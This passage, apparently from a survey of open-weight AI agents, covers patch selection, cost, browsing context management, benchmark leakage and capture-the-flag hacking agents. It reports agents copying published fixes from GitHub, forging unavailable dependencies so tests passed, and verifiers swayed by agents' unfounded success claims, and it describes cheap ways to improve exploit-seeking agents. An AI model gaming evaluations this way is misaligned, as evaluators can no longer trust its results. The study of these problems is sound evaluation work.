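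In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared selection by a trained verifier with selection by tests, using 26 attempts per issue from their own fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They trained a second agent to examine a project's existing tests and write new ones for the reported bug. They filtered the patches by the existing tests, as Agentless does, then ranked the rest by how many new tests they passed. Selection by tests resolved 43.7% of issues, and the verifier resolved 42.8%. Both levelled off well below the 64.4% of issues for which at least one attempt produced a passing patch.

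The generated tests often couldn't distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests did not reproduce the bug, and many others contained errors that made them fail even on the correct fix. On a small number of issues, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

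The trained verifier had a different weakness. A confident summary from the agent can help a bad patch get selected. Whether a patch is correct depends only on the patch, but a verifier that saw only the issue and the patch did worse, at 37.6%, than one that also saw the agent's trajectory. Part of this gap may be legitimate, since a trajectory includes useful evidence such as test output. However, when Jain and colleagues examined a failed SymPy attempt that the verifier had judged correct, they found that the most influential passages were the agent's own statements that it had reproduced the issue and that the fix worked.

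Because the two methods fail for different reasons, Jain and colleagues combined them. They kept only the patches that the verifier scored highest, then ranked those by the number of tests each passed, using the verifier score to break ties. The combination reached 51.0%, about 7 points more than tests alone.

Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, applied the same combination in *DeepSWE* (2025) to DeepSWE-Preview, the model trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. The last column of the table shows how much of the possible gain each selector achieved, where 0% is equivalent to choosing at random and 100% means always finding a passing patch when one exists.

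| Model and selector | Attempts | One attempt | Selected attempt | At least one passes | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, trained verifier | 16 | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% | 51% |
| R2E-Gym, tests | 26 | 34.4% | 43.7% | 64.4% | 31% |
| R2E-Gym, trained verifier | 26 | 34.4% | 42.8% | 64.4% | 28% |
| R2E-Gym, both | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
| DeepSWE-Preview, both | 16 | 42.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% | 58% |

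Even the best selectors in the table achieved little more than half of the possible gain, and most of what they did achieve came from the early attempts. DeepSWE-Preview reached 57.9% with eight attempts, and the next eight added only 1.1 points. Extra tests may be a better use of the budget than extra patches. When Jain and colleagues increased the number of patches from 16 to 21, the score rose from 47.6% to 48.4%. Running the cheaper test-writing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%, but the two results differ by only about five issues.

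A better verifier can raise an agent's score without more attempts. *SWE-World* (2026) trained one that reads an attempt and predicts a full test report without running any code. Selecting from eight attempts per issue, it raised an open-weight agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. On the same attempts, the R2E-Gym verifier and one from OpenHands reached only 59.4% and 59.6%, and both stopped improving reliably before the eighth attempt. Ludwig and colleagues gained less from existing open-source verifiers. Selecting from 32 attempts added 4.5 points to their 32-billion-parameter model's score and up to 7.9 points to those of the smaller models, but the scores remained far below pass@32, the share of issues that at least one of the 32 attempts solved.

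Using a capable general model to score runs doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined the scores that GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent closed model, gave to successful and failed runs on each of 36 terminal tasks. The median gap between scores was 0.049, and on 14 tasks the gap was below 0.02. With gaps this small, a little noise can change which run scores highest.

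There is also a limit that extra attempts can't overcome. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) considers a user who keeps trying until a patch passes the available tests, which sometimes pass incorrect patches. If p is the chance that an attempt is correct, f is the chance that an incorrect one passes, and correct patches always pass, then the chance that the accepted patch is correct is:

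p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. Suppose that 5% of incorrect patches pass. Then 95% of accepted patches are correct on an issue that the model solves half the time, but only 29% are correct on an issue that it solves 2% of the time. More attempts raise the chance that some patch will pass, but not the chance that a passing patch is correct, which is lowest on the hardest issues. This also affects pass@k scores, since the hidden tests of SWE-bench accept some incorrect patches too.

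Selection makes it harder to compare open-weight models with closed ones. Jain and colleagues called their 51.0% competitive with some closed systems, and they list a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 49.0% in one scaffold and 53.0% in another. But their open-weight model had 26 attempts per issue, while the Claude agents did not use that kind of selection. Closed models also benefit from more attempts, and in the same list Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises from 62.3% to 70.3% when it has several.

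### Selecting actions during a run

Full attempts are slow, and most are discarded. Han and colleagues instead select among actions within a single run. Their model, SWE-TRACE, proposes several possible actions at each step, and a trained guide scores them using a checklist written for the particular issue. The checklist includes items such as which files are likely to matter, what kind of edit to expect and whether the agent is repeating checks for no reason. The scaffold then executes only the most promising action.

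The table shows their results for the version based on the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B. Time and number of actions executed are averages per issue.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Minutes | Actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary attempt | 63.5% | 22.4 | 70 |
| Several full attempts, then selection | 69.9% | 63.8 | 392 |
| Guided choice of actions | 71.2% | 36.5 | 128 |

The guide added 7.7 points to the ordinary attempt. Its lead over full attempts is about six issues and could be due to chance, but it took little more than half the time and a third of the actions. A 4-billion-parameter version of the model gained much less, rising from 38.9% to 40.7%. Han and colleagues suggest that the stronger model benefits more because it proposes better actions to choose from.

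Han and colleagues state that the guide is not given the answer, but their formula for the checklist includes the task's test suite as an input. If that suite included the hidden tests, the guide had information that an ordinary user would lack. This needs to be checked before anyone relies on the 71.2%.

Reusing parts of earlier attempts can also make full attempts cheaper. *SWE-Replay* (2026) does this without a trained verifier and reports savings of up to 17.4% compared with starting each attempt from scratch, along with slightly higher resolve rates.

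### What the same money buys

Price has always been part of the argument for repeated attempts. Brown and colleagues compared three models on SWE-bench Lite, running each in Moatless Tools and using 2024 prices.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

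The open-weight model solved more issues for less than a third of the price, but only when the hidden tests were used to pick the right patch. With a selector that achieved half of the possible gain, as the better ones later did, it would have solved about 23% of issues, slightly fewer than either closed model but still at a much lower price.

Price differences have since grown much larger for some models. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's cyber ranges cost about $85 with either of the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The same run cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run costs as much as 71 DeepSeek runs but less than two GLM-5.2 runs, so open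 weights alone don't make a model cheap enough to run a task many times.

The benefit of 71 runs depends almost entirely on the success rate of a single run. The table assumes that the runs are independent and that the user can recognise a success.

| Chance that one run succeeds | Chance that at least one of 71 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 2% | 76% |
| 5% | 97% |

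For $85, a user can run the cheap model 71 times. If each run has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 76%. A closed model that gets only one run for the same money would need a 76% success rate to match that. If the cheap model's success rate is zero, running it 71 times doesn't help.

A small test can't distinguish a model that rarely succeeds from one that never does. AISI ran each model about ten times on its main range, and a model with a 2% success rate would fail all ten runs 82% of the time. Brown and colleagues found both kinds of model on a set of programming contest problems. Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model, solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from the Pythia family, also open-weight, solved none with 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they had seen less code in training.

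Whether more attempts help therefore depends on why a model fails. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on that range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the skill for a particular step or because they lost track of a long task. A missing skill would probably stop every run at the same place, but some of the 71 runs might get further if the model loses track more or less at random.

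Users can also spend money on longer attempts rather than more of them. In a separate analysis of its shorter cyber tasks, AISI found that success rose steadily with the number of tokens allowed, and that models solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. A user who split 100 million tokens into 40 attempts of 2.5 million could fail all of these. DeepSWE-Preview showed the opposite pattern on software issues. Together AI found that raising the model's context limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens added no more than 2 points, while 16 attempts with selection added almost 17. Software issues in SWE-bench usually need only a small change, which would explain why new attempts helped more than longer ones.

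The 71-to-1 cost ratio also does not hold across all tasks and models. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. On the tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, though it ran the open-weight models through other providers. The actual cost depends on the provider or, for users who run the models on their own machines, on hardware and electricity.

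### When checking is free

Capture-the-flag exercises check answers automatically, so nobody has to pick the most promising attempt. The user can submit every flag the agent finds, and pass@k measures what the user achieves. The same is true when the aim is to crash a program, because running it shows whether it crashes. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), small models submitted 3,501 candidate inputs over 360 runs, almost ten per run, which would be impractical if a person had to examine each one.

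*DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) measures what parallel attempts can achieve for a fixed sum under such conditions. It ran groups of open-weight agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 known vulnerabilities in test systems, and calculated successes per $1,000:

successes per $1,000 = (1,000 / average cost per task) × (successful tasks / 869)

Its two set-ups achieved about 19 and 9 successes per $1,000, compared with 4.2 for GPT-5.5, the best closed model in the comparison. These are the developers' own figures. They took the closed models' results from public reports and left out systems with no published costs, so the comparison is not controlled. ExploitGym also shows that an automatic check can miss part of the goal. Agents sometimes captured the flag through a weakness other than the intended one, and the paper excludes these cases from its count.

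Most software work has no such check. A patch may pass every available test and still be wrong or unwelcome to the project's maintainers, and a report of a possible vulnerability may describe a harmless bug, so someone has to review the result. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a cheaper model can raise the total cost of security work if it produces more false candidates, because the money saved on generating candidates is spent on checking them. It recommends comparing the cost of the whole process at a fixed level of quality.

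Suppose each of the 71 cheap runs produces one candidate, and an engineer who costs $60 an hour needs 15 minutes to check each candidate. The runs cost $85, and checking all the candidates costs $1,065. A verifier that forwards only one candidate cuts the checking cost to $15, but may forward the wrong one. A cheap model can also do the filtering, which the same paper describes as one of the most credible near-term uses for open-weight models.

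## What do web browsing and retrieval add?

An agent that retries a task can still draw only on its weights and the files available to it. A search tool lets it look up facts that its training didn't cover or that have changed since. The clearest measurements come from question answering rather than software or security, because several developers of open-weight models have published question-answering scores for the same weights with different browsing set-ups.

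### How a browsing agent works

Most of these scores are for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. A question in this style might ask for a novel whose author trained as a chemist, grew up in a port city and once shared a prize with a poet. A single search is unlikely to find it, so the agent has to find novels that match one clue and check them against the others.

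A browsing agent runs the same loop as a coding agent but with different tools. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, includes the prompt for a browsing agent with tools to search, fetch a document and submit the final answer. The instructions are to make one tool call at a time and to build short queries from the most distinctive clues. Before each call, the model must write what it has learned and why the next call would help.

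The model writes a search query, and the scaffold returns a list of results. The model chooses one to open, and the scaffold adds the page's text to the model's input. The model then notes any useful fact and either follows it up with a new query or drops the lead. In a plain loop, the page's text stays in the input until the run ends, even if the model drops the lead.

Search results on the live web change over time, which makes runs hard to compare. BrowseComp-Plus avoids this problem by pairing 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred family of models, uses it for models with up to 36 billion parameters and allows each at most 100 turns. It uses the original BrowseComp for larger models and warns that the scores are not strictly comparable because the scaffolds differ.

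### When the context fills up

If each page adds 5,000 tokens, about 25 pages fill a 128,000-token context window. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on the open-weight model of the same name, estimates that the model exceeded this limit in at least 20% of its BrowseComp runs. Kimi K2.5, a later open-weight model from Moonshot AI, has a 256,000-token window. Its developers count any run that exceeds this window as a failure unless the scaffold manages the context.

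*QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes a medical search agent, reports that reasoning over long tasks gets sharply worse as the context window nears its limit. It also reports that when the window fills, the agent has often chosen a poor search plan early on and kept following it.

One remedy is to have a model summarise the record and restart the search from the summary. *RECAP*'s template presents the summary to the model as another agent's work and adds the last few turns in full. A scaffold can also delete old tool results. For one benchmark, Kimi K2.5's developers kept only the latest round of results but all of the model's reasoning. The most drastic version, discard-all, removes every earlier tool call and result, so the model restarts with little more than the question. This removes a bad plan that a summary might carry over, but it also loses useful findings.

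Parallel subagents can keep the main context from filling up so quickly. In Kimi K2.5's Agent Swarm, an orchestrator splits the search among subagents.

### The same weights with and without context management

The table gives BrowseComp scores from the developers' own reports. Except for Kimi K3's, the scores without context management come from runs that were much more likely to hit the context window limit.

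| Model | Context window (tokens) | Without management | With management | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 51.4% | 60.2% | Summary |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 51.4% | 67.6% | Discard-all |
| Kimi K2.5 | 256,000 | 60.6% | 74.9% | Discard-all |
| Kimi K2.5 | 256,000 | 60.6% | 78.4% | Agent Swarm |
| Kimi K3 | 1 million | 90.4% | 91.2% | Compaction at 300,000 tokens |

Discard-all added 16.2 points to DeepSeek V3.2's score, which is close to the percentage of runs that had overflowed the context window. Many of those runs had probably failed because they ran out of context, not because the model lacked the skill to finish them. The summary method added only 8.8 points, even though its runs averaged 364 steps.

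*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another open-weight model, suggests that discard-all, which throws away all the findings, works well because it resembles pass@k: the model gets a series of fresh attempts until it finds an answer it can verify. On 200 BrowseComp questions, that model scored 66.0% with discard-all and 57.0% with summaries, but the discard-all runs took 302 steps, compared with 131 for summaries. Across the methods tested, accuracy rose roughly in line with the number of steps.

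DeepSeek also compared discard-all with a scaffold that ran separate attempts in parallel and chose the one with the fewest steps. The two approaches scored about the same, but discard-all took far fewer steps in total. Much of the gain from context management therefore seems to come from a larger search budget, and a fair comparison between models should account for that budget.

Discard-all does not always score highest. In one comparison in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), a summary method scored 46.6% on BrowseComp and a discard method scored 46.0%, a difference well within the reported error. The runs with summaries ended without an answer much more often (38.4% compared with 10.2%).

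The benefit also depends on the questions. *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark designed to require longer searches, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with discard-all and a check that an answer met every condition in the question. These strategies raised the score by 6.8 points to 16.82%, compared with a gain of 14.03 points on BrowseComp. *LoHoSearch* calls the smaller gain marginal, but the agent answered about two-thirds more questions correctly. Context compression even lowered scores on ProgramBench.

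Agent Swarm's 78.4% is 17.8 points above Kimi K2.5's plain score but only 3.5 points above its score with discard-all. Speed is a stronger argument for the swarm. On WideSearch, a benchmark that requires gathering many pieces of information, it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent in elapsed time, which doesn't count the total work done by all the agents. Moonshot AI trained the orchestrator with reinforcement learning, so another model might gain less from the same arrangement.

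Context management made almost no difference for Kimi K3. The announcement *Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026) reports a BrowseComp score of 91.2% with compaction and 90.4% with the full window and no context management. The gap is about ten questions and could easily be due to chance. K3's million-token window has room for most searches, but that may not be the only reason for the small difference, because K3 is also a much stronger model than DeepSeek V3.2. Compaction could still help users who lack the memory to run such a long context.

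### Comparisons with closed models

Context management can change which model appears to be ahead. Without it, DeepSeek V3.2 trailed the closed GPT-5, 51.4% to 54.9%. With the discard-all method, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 12.7 points higher than GPT-5 did without context management. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives no score for GPT-5 with context management.

Closed models also benefit from context management. In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scores 37.0% without it and 57.8% with it, and Gemini 3 Pro scores 37.8% and 59.2%. Both gained about 21 points, compared with 14.3 for Kimi K2.5 with discard-all. The report's text compares K2.5's managed score with the unmanaged scores of these two models, which gives it a lead over Opus of 37.9 points. The lead is 17.1 points when both models use context management.

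A scaffold that manages context also has to suit the model's training. Kimi warns that K3's output may become highly unstable if the scaffold fails to return all of its earlier reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2's chat format removes earlier reasoning whenever a new user message arrives, and some scaffolds, including Terminus, send tool results as user messages. DeepSeek therefore recommends running the model without extended reasoning in such scaffolds. Without reasoning, the model scored 39.3% in Terminus and 37.1% in Claude Code on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. With reasoning, it scored 46.4% in Claude Code, so most of the difference between that score and the Terminus score came from losing the reasoning rather than from the change of scaffold.

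### Beyond browsing benchmarks

BrowseComp is designed to require the web, so it can't show how much search helps on other tasks. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, is a better measure of that because models can also attempt it from memory. The first five rows of the table come from the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* and the last three from Kimi.

| Model | Weights | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
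|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 30.1% | 50.2% | 20.1 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (text questions only) | Open | 25.1% | 40.8% | 15.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 30.8% | 43.2% | 12.4 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 34.5% | 45.5% | 11.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 points |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 43.5% | 56.0% | 12.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 44.5% | 58.0% | 13.5 points |
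| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 53.3% | 63.0% | 9.7 points |

In the older group, the open-weight models gained more from tools than the closed ones. DeepSeek's developers say their model knows less about the world than leading closed models because it had less training, and search could make up for some of that. But Kimi K3 gained slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model. Kimi K2.5's tools also included a Python interpreter, so its gain isn't due to retrieval alone.

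There is less evidence for coding and capture-the-flag tasks. Web search had mixed effects on Cybench, but that result came from two older closed models, so it is weak evidence of what current open-weight models would gain.

Dan and colleagues blocked all web access while agents fixed issues in SWE-Bench Pro V2, and Kimi K3 still scored 97.5%, so search could have added at most 2.5 points. The tasks' instructions had been carefully repaired, however, and some include facts that an agent might otherwise have looked up, such as the exact version of a dependency. An agent working with an unfamiliar library or a recently disclosed vulnerability could need the web much more.

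### Finding the published answer

The main objection to scores achieved with web access is that the agent may have found the solution instead of working it out. This is especially likely on benchmarks built from public projects, because the accepted fix is usually on GitHub.

Dan and colleagues found that an unnamed frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved in the original SWE-Bench Pro. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are almost a third of the copied solutions and 15.6% of the benchmark's 731 tasks.

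The model could evidently solve most of the 351 tasks without copying, so a copied fix doesn't prove that it lacked the skill. The 114 failures don't all prove a lack of skill either, because an agent can fail a task on one run and solve it on another. In a second project, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, Dan and colleagues report that blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Chance alone would have produced roughly equal numbers, so the leaks must have raised the score considerably.

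Agents vary in how often they look for solutions. In a later test with network access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. This model is also closed. An open-weight model with the same tools could reach the same pages, but it could copy from them at quite a different rate.

Cutting off the network also led some agents to fake software dependencies they couldn't download, and their work passed when the evaluator ran the tests on the same machine. Claude Opus 5, Gemini and the open-weight Inkling all did this. Dan and colleagues therefore apply each patch to a clean copy of the project before grading it, which excludes any files the agent forged outside the patch. They also removed the fixes from the project history stored with each task. None of these measures can remove fixes that a model memorised in training.

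Looking things up is still a useful skill. Programmers often read documentation and other projects' bug reports, and security researchers read about known vulnerabilities. Even copying a fix can be right, for example when a user has an old version of a program and the maintainers have already repaired the bug. But a benchmark score is supposed to predict how an agent will do on new problems, for which no one has published a fix.

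A practical test is whether the same kind of source would be available for a new task. A library's manual would be, as would web pages containing the facts behind a BrowseComp question, but not the accepted patch for an issue or a page that reproduces the question with its answer. Agents may also find solutions to capture-the-flag tasks taken from past competitions, since players often publish them afterwards.

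Blocking the whole web, as SWE-Bench Pro V2 does, prevents models from copying the fix but also removes access to documentation. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* instead blocks a list of sites, which keeps more useful material available but could miss a copy of the fix hosted elsewhere. A static collection of documents, like the one in BrowseComp-Plus, could avoid both problems if it contained only documentation from before each fix. Running the same weights with and without that collection would then measure what retrieval adds to coding.

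## How do open-weight models perform in capture-the-flag contests when given tools?

Past capture-the-flag contests have produced hundreds of challenges, and much of the research on open-weight models uses three collections of them. In 2024, open-weight models solved almost none of the harder challenges. By August 2025, a 32-billion-parameter model with suitable training had come within a few challenges of strong closed models on the easiest collection, but it still trailed the best closed models on the other two.

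### Three collections of challenges

All three collections cover cryptography, digital forensics, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and exploiting flaws in programs.

| Collection | Tasks | Origin | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (2023) | 100 | picoCTF, a practice site | High school |
| NYU CTF Bench (2024) | 200 | CSAW, New York University's yearly contest, 2017–2023 | University |
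| Cybench (2024) | 40 | Four contests, 2022–2024 | Professional |

According to Zhang and colleagues, the InterCode-CTF tasks took the benchmark's creators an average of 3.5 minutes to solve. CSAW's organisers rated each challenge subjectively, giving it between 1 and 500 points. Zhang and colleagues judge one of the top-rated CSAW challenges comparable to a Cybench task that took the fastest human team 45 minutes, while Cybench's hardest task took far longer.

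In each collection, the agent works in a Linux container with a shell and gets a description of the challenge and any files that come with it. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) also gives the model functions for creating files, checking a flag and giving up, and a decompiler for the challenges that need one. Cybench uses Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security work, and connects the agent to separate containers that run the target systems.

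The original benchmark setups tightly limited how much models could do and see. InterCode-CTF allowed ten commands per task, showed the model only its last five commands and cut each output to 500 characters. Cybench allowed 15 turns and limited the model's input to 6,000 tokens.

### Scores at launch

The first tests on InterCode-CTF covered two closed models, and the better one, GPT-4, solved 40 of the 100 tasks. Shao and colleagues tested both open-weight and closed models on NYU CTF Bench, giving each model five attempts at each task. The open-weight models, Llama 3 and Mixtral, solved none of the 200 tasks, while among the closed models GPT-4 solved ten and Claude 3 solved eight.

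The scaffold may partly explain why Llama 3 and Mixtral scored zero. Neither model had a built-in format for calling tools, so the scaffold had to translate the instructions for them. All of their failures were wrong answers, whereas GPT-4 often gave up or ran out of turns. Llama 3 and Mixtral may have been guessing flags instead of using the tools, but the failure counts alone aren't enough to confirm this.

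Zhang and colleagues tested three open-weight models on Cybench, giving each one attempt per task. They also ran each model with guiding questions that lead up to the flag.

| Model | Weights | Unguided | With guiding questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Open | 7.5% | 5.0% |
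| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Open | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Llama 3.1 405B solved three tasks without guidance, compared with seven for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With guiding questions, each solved six. This suggests the open-weight model could carry out some attacks it did not plan by itself, but its gain of three tasks in a single run is weak evidence. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, and no open-weight model solved one that had taken more than 9 minutes.

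Llama scored 7.5% with a single scaffold that had a very short memory. The paper compared scaffolds only for closed models, so it does not show how much a better one would have raised Llama's score.

### Interactive tools and a plain agent

Debuggers and connections to remote servers stay open for further input, so they don't suit an agent loop that waits for each command to finish. EnIGMA, a scaffold that Abramovich and colleagues released in 2024, added tools that let the model keep such sessions going. It solved 72 of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks. However, *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that systems of this kind performed strongly only with leading closed models, not with open ones.

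Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research then did better without interactive tools, solving 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF tasks (95%) in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024). They used only closed OpenAI models. GPT-4o chose the actions, and o1-preview wrote a plan partway through the run.

Their agent kept its full history of commands, with up to 3,500 characters of each output, and had 30 turns. The researchers installed software that earlier runs had tried to use. They had the model write a thought before each action and used an OpenAI feature that forces the model's output into a fixed structure. They then changed one part of the agent at a time.

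| Change | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini chooses the actions | 71 |
| No structured output | 73 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No additional software | 78 |
| 10-second limit on commands | 78 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan | 79 |

Apart from the model, the output format mattered most, as it did for gpt-oss and for patches in software engineering. No other part accounted for more than four solved tasks, but the changes had a large effect together. In the original set-up, GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks with ten attempts per task, while the final agent had only five attempts per task.

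Comparing 95% with 72% overstates the lead over EnIGMA, because Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that no longer existed. If EnIGMA solved none of those, it solved 72 of the remaining 85, or 85%. It also had only one attempt at each task. The experiment shows that a plain scaffold can do very well on easy challenges, but interactive tools may still help on harder ones.

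Open-weight models can use nearly everything in this agent. Software for running them can also force their output into a fixed structure, so the design does not depend on OpenAI. But the fall to 71 tasks with GPT-4o mini suggests that a weaker model would gain less from it.

### What eight GPU-hours added to a Qwen model

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how far a user could improve an open-weight agent on a small budget. (This Wei is not the lead author of *SWE-RL*.) They argue that a risk assessment should not treat an agent as fixed, because an attacker can keep improving it.

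The threat model is an attacker with a fixed amount of computing power who can change the model and the scaffold but can't consult a stronger model or add expert knowledge. The agent can improve only by making its own attempts and learning whether each one succeeded. This restriction keeps the test focused on what the released weights make possible. It also makes the estimate conservative, since real attackers can get outside help.

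The attacker can improve the agent in five ways.

| Method | What changes | Trains the weights | Usable with only one attempt at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Number of attempts | No | No |
| Longer runs | Maximum number of turns | No | Yes |
| Prompt refinement | Task prompt, after each failure | No | No |
| Workflow refinement | Scaffold, tested on practice tasks | No | Yes |
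| Self-training | Weights, using successful practice runs | Yes | Yes |

The last column reflects whether an attacker can keep retrying. An attacker with a copy of a program can reset it and try again indefinitely, but a live system may lock an account or block an address after a few failures, so the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand and then make one attempt.

Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model that several software-engineering projects also used as a student. They ran it in the scaffold from NYU CTF Bench, without the option to give up, and split 90 InterCode-CTF tasks into 54 for practice and 36 for testing. With one attempt of up to 20 turns per task, the agent solved 58% of the test tasks on average.

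The budget was 8 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 processor, which cost less than $36. Within it, the best method raised performance by more than 40% relative to the 58% baseline. The resulting success rate is at least:

0.58 × 1.4 ≈ 0.81

On 36 tasks, that is an increase from about 21 solved to about 29.

Prompt refinement gave the largest gain and needs no training. After a failed attempt, the model reads the record of that attempt and its earlier refinements, then writes an addition to the task prompt for the next attempt. This requires one extra call to the model per attempt. Refinement worked better than retrying with the same prompt, probably because such retries often repeat the same mistake.

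The 40% figure compares a single baseline attempt with a best result that counts success in any of several attempts, so part of the gain would have come from retrying without any refinement. The comparison is still fair for an attacker who can reset the target and recognise a flag, since the $36 includes the extra attempts, but the figure doesn't apply to a live system that allows only one attempt.

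For self-training, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on only 33 of its own successful practice runs. After five passes through the data, it did better on the test tasks for every number of attempts they tried. After ten passes, its attempts had become more alike, so repeated attempts helped less. Workflow refinement, in which the same model repeatedly rewrote the scaffold, also produced a version that beat the original, but scores varied a lot between rewrites. Both methods use much of a small budget on practice tasks before the attack begins.

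The gains from longer runs shrank as the turn limit rose from 10 to 30. The agent often got stuck repeating one command, and the record of the run could outgrow the context window. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators raise the number of attempts and turns until the score stops improving, and show that it has stopped.

The fixed-budget comparison covered only the easiest of the three collections. On NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, more attempts and longer runs both helped, with diminishing returns. The comparison therefore doesn't show that $36 would buy a 40% gain on professional challenges, where a model may have no partial success to build on.

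### Training on trajectories

Training trajectories are harder to collect in security than in software engineering because the organizers of most contests take the servers offline afterwards, though contestants' write-ups explaining their solutions remain online.

*Cyber-Zero* turns contest write-ups into trajectories without running any challenge. Zhuo and colleagues collected 6,188 write-ups from 543 contests, leaving out the contests in their test collections. They used two instances of the open-weight DeepSeek-V3. One acted as the contestant and received only the challenge. The other simulated the computer's terminal, with access to the write-up and the flag, and could insert a short hint when the contestant was stuck. The researchers kept the 9,464 runs that reached the correct flag and passed checks on format and consistency. One risk of this method is that a simulated terminal can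 produce output that no real computer would.

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the same team used real environments instead. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the files to set up 658 challenges from a public archive in containers. Then DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder attempted the challenges, sometimes with a write-up as a hint. The team kept at most two successful runs per challenge, with the hints removed, for a total of 486 runs.

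Both projects fine-tuned Qwen3 models and tested them in EnIGMA+, the team's revision of EnIGMA. EnIGMA+ limits each run to 40 turns instead of $3, because a fixed budget allows more turns with a cheap model than with an expensive one. The table gives single-attempt results in this scaffold and excludes 17 tasks that the team couldn't get running.

| Model | Weights | InterCode-CTF (91 tasks) | NYU CTF Bench (192) | Cybench (40) |
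|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 86.8% | 18.2% | 30.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 85.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 81.3% | 14.1% | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | Open | 82.5% | 6.2% | 27.5% |
| Kimi K2 | Open | 72.5% | 4.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Open | 70.3% | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-32B with CTF-Dojo training | Open | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% |
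| Qwen3-32B with Cyber-Zero training | Open | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% |

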